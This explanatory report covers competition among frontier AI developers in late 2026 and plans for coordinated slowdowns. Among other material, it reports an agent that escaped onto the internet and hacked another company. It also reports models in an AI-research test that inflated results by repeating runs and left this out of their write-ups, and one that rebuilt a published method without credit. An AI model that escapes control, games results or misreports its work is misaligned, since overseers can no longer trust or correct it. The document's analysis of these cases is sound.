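# Frontier AI with several developers, and planning for coordinated responses

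## Frontier developers, competition and coordination: the basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, whether or not its maker has released it. A frontier developer is a company or state project able to train one. As of December 2026 there are several, nearly all in the United States and China, and they compete hard. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone can understand or control, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If the signatories are right, the obvious remedy is for developers or governments to act together. Whether they should plan for that, and what a plan would need, depends first on who the developers are, how close they are to one another and what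 "acting together" could mean.

### How developers make a frontier model

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds a neural network a vast body of text, and the network predicts each next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to raise the probability of the correct continuation. The average prediction error, called the pretraining loss, is the mean of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the piece of text that actually came next. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, equal to *e* raised to the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the network's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely continuations. Some proposals for limits on capability refer to this measure.

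The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the better-graded behaviour more likely. This stage has become more important since mid-2023. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) recalls that the company then saw the first results that made it confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering. For Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI started from a larger pretrained model than it had used for Grok 4.6, then ran reinforcement learning for longer and on harder tasks, many of which take hours to complete (*Introducing Grok 4.7*, 2026). The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long jobs at a computer's command line, rose from 20.3% to 38.0%, though the company also let the newer model work at a higher effort setting.

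Models acquire their abilities through training, without anyone writing them in by hand. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed" and large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. Any agreement between developers therefore has to rely on testing for dangerous abilities during and after training, because developers cannot identify them from a model's design.

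Frontier AI development requires chips, data, researchers and money. In Pachocki's account, computing power has mattered most. OpenAI concluded around 2017 that larger training runs gave consistent returns, and he regards most new algorithms since then as discoveries made along the way, usually by people with access to a lot of computing power. Few organisations can afford that much. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the British policy institute Chatham House, cites a projection by OpenAI's chief executive that a single future training run could require $100 billion in capital. The paper also points out that the developers depend on a few firms: Nvidia and TSMC for chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft for much of the cloud infrastructure.

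A company that has fallen behind can still narrow the gap by spending heavily. After a disappointing model, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to lead Meta's AI effort. Elon Musk merged his company xAI into SpaceX, which gave it computing power and proprietary data, and agreed to buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) credits this spending with bringing both companies back within reach of the leaders.

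### The main developers in December 2026

People usually compare developers by giving their models the same tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. Office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each count for a quarter of the score. The firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page shows Anthropic's model in first place, with 65 points. On 17 November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above its predecessor and just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

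| Developer | Country | Model | Standing on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 (November) |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 (November) |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 (November) |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 on the older version 4.3, when the leaders had 53 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | US | Grok 4.6 | Level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in August, on an older version |
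| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 (October) |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 | 40 on the older version 4.3 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 (October) |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 (October) |

The Chinese developers in the table publish open weights, so anyone can download a model's parameters, run it and modify it. Moonshot did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The leading American developers mostly sell access and keep the weights private, although Meta has released some smaller open models.

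The order is rough and changes with the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering. Kimi K3.1 Pro was well down the table but had the best score on one of the nine tests in October. SpaceXAI is hard to place for a similar reason. Musk predicted in August that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". When it came out in September, the company's own comparison showed it behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on four of seven tests and ahead on the other three.

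The size of the gaps also depends on the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used ratings from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March, Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481) were within 22 points of one another. Under the standard formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the top company's model to the fourth company's about 53 times in 100. The gaps are much larger on harder tasks. When Artificial Analysis moved its index to harder and more private tests in October, the gap between the best model overall and the best Chinese open model went from 3 points to 12. Much of that increase may come from the new tests, so it is weak evidence that the Chinese companies suddenly fell further behind.

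Public rankings also leave out models that developers use inside their own companies before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, a practice called internal deployment. Axios reported in August that the leading companies had more capable unreleased models, including some they considered too sensitive for the public. A ranking of released models can therefore have the order wrong, and outsiders have no good way to tell.

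### One leader or several

Frontier AI development is multipolar when several independent developers reach similar capabilities at similar times. It is unipolar when one developer or joint project is so far ahead that the others cannot constrain it.

The contrast goes back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers what might happen if machines surpassed human intellect in virtually every domain. Bostrom suggests that the first such machine might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough to dominate the world completely. It could then form a singleton, a world order with only one effective decision-making agency at the highest level. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

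Bostrom was writing about the world's long-run outcome. The question here is about the years before that, which can look quite different. Five companies might remain about equally advanced until one gains a permanent lead. A single project might be far ahead for a while and then lose its advantage through leaks, imitation or departing staff. Bostrom's singleton also need not be a company or a machine, since a world government with real authority would fit the definition.

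The distance between developers is best measured in time. A developer's lead is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. If a rival takes five months to match today's best model, the lead today is five months, however far the leader has moved on by then. Leads matter for coordination because a company with a two-year lead could spend six months on safety work and still be in front, while one with a two-month lead could not. The company with the longer lead has less need of an agreement, and outsiders would have the most trouble holding it to any commitment.

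### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, could upset these distances. AI systems already do part of this work. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, and that the company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The first figure measures effort and doesn't show how much faster the research goes. Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, offers a good test, which is whether the gains from one round of improvement make the next round more effective. Suppose the first round takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Then any number of rounds fits within twenty-four months. If each round instead becomes harder as quickly as the researchers become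 faster, every round takes twelve months and progress doesn't accelerate. In the accelerating case, a rival three months behind starts out a quarter of a round behind, but is a whole round behind by the third round, which lasts only three months. According to Turing Post, the parts that are still difficult are choosing worthwhile problems and checking results reliably. Pachocki, who can see OpenAI's internal results, has "a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement.

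### The range of coordinated responses

A coordinated response is action that several developers or governments take together, on agreed terms, when AI capabilities or incidents reach a set level. Most of the options are much milder than a halt to all AI research, which is what people often take "coordination" to mean.

The mildest coordinated response is to share information about what has gone wrong. Der Spiegel (2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which an AI agent got onto the internet, hacked into another AI company's system and stole data, and several days passed before anyone noticed. Other developers could check their own models for the same behaviour if they heard about it promptly and in detail. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) proposes that leading developers share safety research and what they learn about new risks. Even this carries risks, because a full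 report may expose a security hole or reveal to competitors what a new model can do.

Common safety standards would hold all large developers to the same tests. At present each one writes its own safety framework, a published policy that links levels of capability to required safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI suggested agreeing on standards for control evaluations, which check whether safeguards would work against a model that was trying to get around them, and compared the idea to building codes and fire standards. Pachocki wants to turn the companies' separate policies into widely mandated safety requirements for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

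A bar of that kind can already slow a company down if it has to wait until its safeguards are good enough. Pacing means slowing down on purpose so that safety work can keep up while development continues. A pause is a temporary stop to some or all training, evaluation or release of frontier models. Pauses range from a two-week stop to one kind of training at one company, which the company can decide on alone, to a worldwide halt to all large training runs, which requires agreement from others.

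A treaty usually appears at the far end of such lists, but it differs in kind from the other entries because it is a legal form, and states can put almost anything into it. How firmly a response binds is therefore a separate choice from how much it restricts. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments adopted binding conventions on nuclear safety that, according to Chatham House, Cold War tensions had previously blocked. One of them mainly requires states to notify others of an accident whose effects could cross borders. An AI treaty could likewise cover only incident reports, while a few companies could agree to a severe slowdown without a treaty, if the law allowed it.

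### Preparing a response and carrying it out

Preparing a coordinated response means developing the measurements, the ways of checking compliance and the legal powers it would need, and choosing a trigger, which is the measurement or event that sets an agreed action in motion. Carrying out the response means slowing or stopping something. Someone can support preparation and oppose a slowdown today, just as they can want a central bank to have emergency powers without wanting it to use them now.

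Press coverage of *Pacing the Frontier* shows how easily preparing for a slowdown can be confused with calling for one. Its signatories, including Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time" and asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, described this fairly accurately as a request for help with a slowdown plan. The headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented it as a demand for the slowdown itself, which *Pacing the Frontier* does not make.

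Some signatories may well want a slowdown. In early September Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring (getting models to act as intended, and checking that they do) well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until shared safety bars existed. But what he signed in July does not commit him or the other 1,170 signatories to a slowdown. OpenAI's position in November 2025 was more cautious. It favoured mechanisms to reduce racing between developers, treated a slowdown of the whole field as a question for later study, and wanted minimal new regulation for AI at the capability level of the time.

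The case for preparing early rests partly on how international agreements tend to come about. Wilkinson and colleagues think governments will probably reach a serious agreement on AI only after a crisis, once doing nothing has become politically worse than acting. They add that not every crisis leads to reform. If they are right, there may be little time between the crisis and the decision, and governments will have to work with whatever tests, staff and draft rules they already have. Critics of such plans object that a government with the machinery for slowing AI may use it too early, or for other ends.

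## Why several developers keep reaching the frontier, and what could leave one ahead

The research group Epoch AI compiles the Epoch Capabilities Index from many separate tests. The top score passed from OpenAI to Google in March 2025, back to OpenAI in April and to Google again in November. A year later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record with 169 points, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. So far no developer has stayed far ahead for long. Whether that continues depends on how quickly an advance at one company reaches the others, and on whether anything could let one company or government advance faster than its ideas leak out.

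### How an advance reaches other developers

A company with enough capital can buy much of what it needs to catch up. Nvidia sells chips to any customer the export rules allow, and the large cloud companies rent theirs out, so a follower can train on much the same machines as the leader. Meta and SpaceXAI got back into contention this way. Supply is also growing, and Bogaart and colleagues estimate that newly added computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Some of this capacity comes from companies other than Nvidia. Broadcom, which produces Google's own AI chips, doubled the total computing power of those it shipped from one quarter to the next.

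Know-how also spreads when researchers change companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Most of the American companies have their headquarters in California, which generally refuses to enforce clauses that stop staff from joining a competitor. Researchers who leave cannot lawfully take code, but they remember which expensive experiments failed, so a new employer need not pay to repeat them. The movement of researchers between countries is less clear. Dan Wang writes in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution, November 2026) that higher pay and more computing power still draw many Chinese researchers to American companies. Yet The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports an 89% fall in the movement of AI talent to the United States. Both can be true, since researchers already in the United States may stay while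 fewer arrive. In that case, more of the next generation's know-how will build up elsewhere.

A follower can also learn a lot just from knowing that an approach works, because it can then put its computing power there and avoid approaches that fail. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, the following January, and Epoch AI scores it at 139 against 135 for o1-preview. DeepSeek had passed o1-preview in four months, though it was still behind OpenAI, which had reached 142 by then. DeepSeek published both its method and R1's weights, so other developers didn't have to work out the method themselves.

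Companies think their methods are worth guarding. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had most of the key evidence redacted because it "could accelerate other AI developers".

Open weights spread capability most directly, because a follower can start from a finished model and spend its money on further training. They also give that capability to people who don't want to become developers. Epoch's researchers gave Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 the Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but users had not yet received. Working alone in an offline test, the model turned those fixes into attacks on six recent versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart and colleagues. It failed to do this with Chrome. GLM-5.3 scores less than half as high as Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' index, so a model far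 behind the frontier can still be dangerous.

### Distillation and the accusation against six Chinese companies

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer that is behind can send the leader's model many questions and train its own model to produce similar answers. This saves the most computation in the reinforcement learning stage, where a model may need hundreds of attempts at a hard problem before one succeeds and gives it something to learn from. A follower that has the leader's worked solutions can learn from those instead. However, a model trained only on a stronger model's answers has little to learn from once it has caught up.

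On 8 September 2026 three American agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory on distillation (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also used grey-market resellers, known as "transfer stations", to get around the American companies' regional restrictions. The agencies alleged that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax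 product.

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they allege that these companies broke the terms of use to extract restricted capabilities, and that the practice forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of how they develop AI. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million for V3, the model underlying R1, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, credits that figure with convincing markets that a frontier model could be cheap.

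Some of the dates in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, months after the original V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek did release. Even so, the list can't show how much distillation contributed to the original R1, which made the company famous.

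The volume of distilled data is also inconclusive, because its importance depends on the stage of training. DeepSeek's technical report says V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, of which five billion distilled tokens would be about 0.03%. But five billion would be a huge amount in later training, where a developer may use well under a million carefully chosen examples.

People close to the matter disagree about how much of the narrowing gap distillation explains. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one unnamed American official described it as Washington's main explanation, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July talks as a standard technique. The "one factor" view seems more likely, because Moonshot and DeepSeek also have able researchers, published methods to draw on and many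 chips, though outsiders cannot separate the effects. A fair test would be how much further the Chinese companies fell behind if the American ones managed to stop them from distilling their models.

The agencies recommend that the American companies watch for accounts with suspicious patterns of use, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence among model developers and cloud providers. Sharing intelligence would be a coordinated response among competitors, though one against outsiders.

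### How far apart the developers are

Measuring a lead takes a scale that stays useful for years, and single tests don't last that long. A weak model and a very weak one both score 0% on a hard test, and two strong models both score 100% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, get round this by stitching about 40 tests together. They give each model one number for capability, *C*, and each test a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*, for how sharply scores rise as models improve. A standard S-shaped curve connects them:

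expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

On a test with a slope of 0.2, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, and one that is 10 points more capable should score 88%. Models 30 and 40 points above the difficulty should both score over 99%, so the test can no longer separate them and a harder one is needed. A computer program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the published scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided that each shares some tests with other models. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

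Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number per model is a simplification. A company can train a model to do well on well-known tests without improving it much elsewhere, and scores depend on how the tester runs the model. The index is better for showing a trend over several releases than for ranking two models with similar scores.

The American leaders are very close. Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by 5 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes that lead worth a little over four months of progress. The rise from GPT-5's 150 to Fable 5.2's 174 took fifteen months, or about 19 points a year, and at that rate the lead is about three months. It was probably shorter still, because OpenAI followed about a week later with GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts those two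 models at the top of the index. Gaps of this size are also near the limit of what the method can detect. Epoch gives GPT-6 Astra only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which scored below it.

Chinese developers are further back. Every model at the frontier of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag over that period at seven months, with a range of four to 14. Wang's estimate for November 2026 is six to nine months, which suggests little change. The Next Web's account of the Stanford report puts the two countries' best models only 2.7% apart, but it dates from the spring, before Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests and the gap it measured widened.

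In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate that open models were on average four months, or 8 points on the index, behind closed ones between January and May 2026. Their October 2025 estimate was three months. The four-month and 8-point figures seem inconsistent, since 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. They probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps. If a closed model gains 4 points in a day, an open model that later matches it makes up several months' worth of points at once. Anyone who writes a rule about leads will have to specify whether it measures them in months or index points.

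These scores also miss unreleased models. Suppose a company finishes a model in June, uses it for its own research, and releases it in December. For six months the index shows the company's older model, and the published lead is wrong by however much the new one would have added. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump in the spring, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. A steady acceleration appears only after adding the scores of models that Anthropic used internally. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that companies run their own models with far more computing power than their customers can afford, so even a released model may do more for its maker than for anyone else.

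This makes the index less useful as a warning. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but that period begins only when the faster models reach the public.

### Cost, export controls and mergers

Catching up gets cheaper every year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability about sixfold annually. If a training run costs $1 billion today, matching its result would cost about $170 million a year from now and $28 million the year after. But reaching the new frontier costs more each time, and Chatham House cites a projection of $100 billion for a single future run. Together, these trends should produce a small group of leaders with many developers not far behind, which roughly matches the scores. The leading group could shrink to two or three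 if costs outgrow what investors will pay.

The Next Web reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Computing power is also uneven, and American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China to keep it that way. Bogaart and colleagues find that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and Wang also puts the ratio at seven to one. A count by location misses any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Despite the sevenfold disadvantage, Chinese companies lag by only six to nine months, so the controls have not kept them away from the frontier. The controls may matter more if research itself comes to be done by AI systems running on chips.

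Export controls can also restrict access to a model. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that an American export-control directive made Anthropic's Fable 5 unavailable to the public in June 2026. Such an order hurts the developer's competitive position by reducing its revenue, but helps it by preventing rivals from distilling or studying a model that the developer can still use internally. Voluntarily withholding a model has the same effects.

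A merger would immediately change the leads. If the first and second companies combined, the new company's lead would be over the third, and it would have both companies' chips. If a government took over or merged all the American developers, its only competitors would be the Chinese ones, and its lead would grow from a few weeks or months to Wang's estimate of six to nine months. The race would continue with two competitors instead of five or six. Whether a single project would be safer is a separate question.

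### How many developers to expect

Forecasters have written much more about when AI will reach various abilities than about how many companies will reach them. The closest available forecast counts models rather than companies. In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected how many new models each year would use at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run to date. Their median projection was 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. One company can easily produce three such models in a year, so this is consistent with about five developers. Some of these models would use only a tenth of the leader's computing power, which may not be enough to compete at the frontier. The forecast suggests that rising costs alone will not leave a single developer by 2028, but it does not cover mergers or automated research.

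Other countries could also produce frontier developers. Several governments have worried about depending on American or Chinese models. One idea, popular in Europe, is for middle powers to jointly fund a laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", computing sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The fund would cover about a fifth of that projected $100 billion training run.

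Past attempts show what a middle power might expect. A government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates released Falcon-180B in September 2023. The model scores 111 in Epoch AI's table, a level that OpenAI had passed about eighteen months earlier. The French company Mistral was almost a year behind with Mistral Large in February 2024 and about eight months behind with Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, although the margin of error on the last score is wide. A well-funded joint project could probably stay six months to a year behind the frontier. Its members would then have a model that no one else could switch off, and perhaps a seat at negotiations. Any agreement would also have to satisfy one more party.

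The case against middle powers training their own models is that year-old capabilities are available more cheaply as open weights. Some middle powers also have better ways to gain influence. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, so the Netherlands can influence frontier AI without training models.

### Whether AI can take over the research

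The factors described so far would leave the leading developers months apart. The usual reason for thinking one might pull far ahead is recursive self-improvement. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the first company to automate AI research stands to gain a decisive advantage, which gives it a strong motive to remove people from the process.

In October 2026 Epoch published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a direct test of whether models can do that research alone. The researchers picked a recent paper that two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen. It was on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave each model a strong existing method as a starting point, 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The models had to come up with a new technique,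 program it, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Each model's score was the share of the human technique's improvement that it achieved.

Sol's method achieved 35% of the human gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared results at equal running times and removed gains that fell outside the rules, the figure dropped to 15%. The remaining gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all.

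Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their working notes show they knew it would have this effect. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out. A company that relied on such research would need people to check every result, which would use up much of the time it hoped to save.

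GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while the researchers were finishing their work, and the models' training data probably included the published paper. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding the human technique, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper, and nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. This matters for how capability spreads as well as for automation, because a published method reaches rivals and even their models, but someone still has to make it work.

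The results cover only one problem, and Epoch calls them early, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. METR times people on a large set of tasks, and the length of the longest tasks that models can complete has doubled about every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer tasks and some that require judgment. One was to design new evaluations for AI models, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies and warns that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

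A company can still get well ahead by using AI to greatly speed up its research, long before its models can run a project alone. An assistant that can't choose a research direction may be able to do in a night the programming that used to take a month. METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities have been advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with AI probably responsible for most of the change.

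### What happens to a three-month lead

Suppose two developers are three months apart, and the leader reaches a level of automation that makes its research four times as fast. The follower reaches the same level three months later and speeds up by the same amount. We can measure capability in months of progress at the old speed, with zero as the level at which the speedup begins.

| Months since the leader automated | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Capability gap | Lead in time |
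|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 3 months |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 6 | 3 months |
| 2 | 8 | −1 | 9 | 3 months |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 3 months |
| 6 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 3 months |

The lead stays at three months because the follower goes through the same stages three months later. The capability gap always equals the leader's progress over the past three months, so it grows to the equivalent of 12 months of ordinary progress. That gap is large but not unprecedented, since Chinese models were once 14 months behind American ones on Epoch's index and recovered.

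Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference to where the two developers would be nine months after the leader automated, as the next table shows.

| Assumption | Capability gap | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 | 3 months |
| Half of the leader's extra progress spills over until the follower automates | 4.8 | 1.2 months |
| Research speeds up again, to eightfold, once a developer reaches 12 | 24 | 3 months |
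| Automation makes the follower only twice as fast | 24 | 6 months behind, 12 to catch up |
| Research falls back to its old speed once a developer reaches 24 | 3 | 3 months |

If the leader makes four months of ordinary progress each month, the follower can pick up half of the three extra months through departing staff, distillation or published papers. The follower then advances 2.5 months per month and reaches automation after 1.2 months instead of three, which permanently shrinks the lead. A leader that keeps its best models and methods to itself cuts off these spillovers.

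A second acceleration doubles the capability gap but doesn't change the lead in time. For the lead to grow, the follower has to gain less from automation than the leader did. A follower that becomes only twice as fast is at 12 after nine months, a level the leader passed six months earlier. At that speed, it would need another 12 months to reach the leader's present 36. The most obvious cause would be a shortage of chips, because automated researchers and their experiments both run on computing power. With a seventh of America's supply, Chinese developers might reach automation only a few months late but benefit from it much less. Export controls would then begin to have the effect that they have not clearly had so far.

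A fast period may end, as in the last row. If the easy discoveries run out, or if experiments can't be sped up, the follower closes most of the gap within three months.

Whether 12 or 24 months of ordinary progress would be decisive depends on what a developer could do with it before its rival caught up. Three months might be long enough to break into a rival's computers, but it is a short time to turn better software into factories, weapons or political power.

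## How competition affects the caution developers take

The leading American developers are months apart, so a rival may overtake a company that stops to run more safety tests. Whether this pressure makes companies careless depends on what they gain by being first, what they would lose in a disaster and what they expect their rivals to do. Researchers have studied the question with mathematical models, role-playing games and experiments in which volunteers race for money.

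### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that researchers still cite and extend. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

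A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, meaning how much it minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability *μ* determines how much skipping precautions helps a team win. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which seldom changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but nearly always does if they range from 0 to 0.1.

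Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* to it, provided the AI works, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is that the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk *ε* of disaster, which comes to *ε*/*n*. No team wants to change its safety when gain and cost are equal:

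*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = *μ*/(*ne*)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the equilibrium safety level is the smaller of 1 and *μ*/(*ne*). With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. All of them would do better under a binding agreement. If two teams both took full precautions, each would still win half the time and there would be no disaster, so each would have an expected payoff of 0.5 instead of the 0.25 it gets in the race.

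Giving the teams more information makes the outcome worse. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to 1. With *e* = 1, a team at 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.7 if its nearest rival is at 0.2, but only 0.1 if the rival is at 0.8. The next table shows the chance of disaster in each case when *μ* = 1.

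| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | All known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Real developers are probably closest to the last column, because public rankings show roughly where everyone stands, though unreleased models hide part of the picture. Halving enmity lowers the risk in every row. Extra teams usually raise it, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, the winner of a crowded race is unlikely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

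The percentages follow from the chosen values and are not forecasts. The model also rests on the strong assumption that there is a single race with a single prize. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that followers in many industries do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneers' research and learn from their mistakes. If that holds for AI, companies have less reason to rush.

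### When safety work also improves the product

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution slows a developer down, but some safety research makes models better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came largely from researchers interested in safety, and it helped make ChatGPT usable.

The model can allow for this by assuming that safety work improves performance enough to make up for half the speed it takes away, so that a team's score is *c* − *s*/2. Cutting safety then raises the score by only half as much, and equilibrium safety doubles to 2*μ*/(*ne*). If *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team now takes full precautions when there are two teams, and chooses a safety level of 0.4 when there are five. The increase only applies to safety work that also improves performance. Waiting another month for test results doesn't make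 a model more capable, so competition still discourages it.

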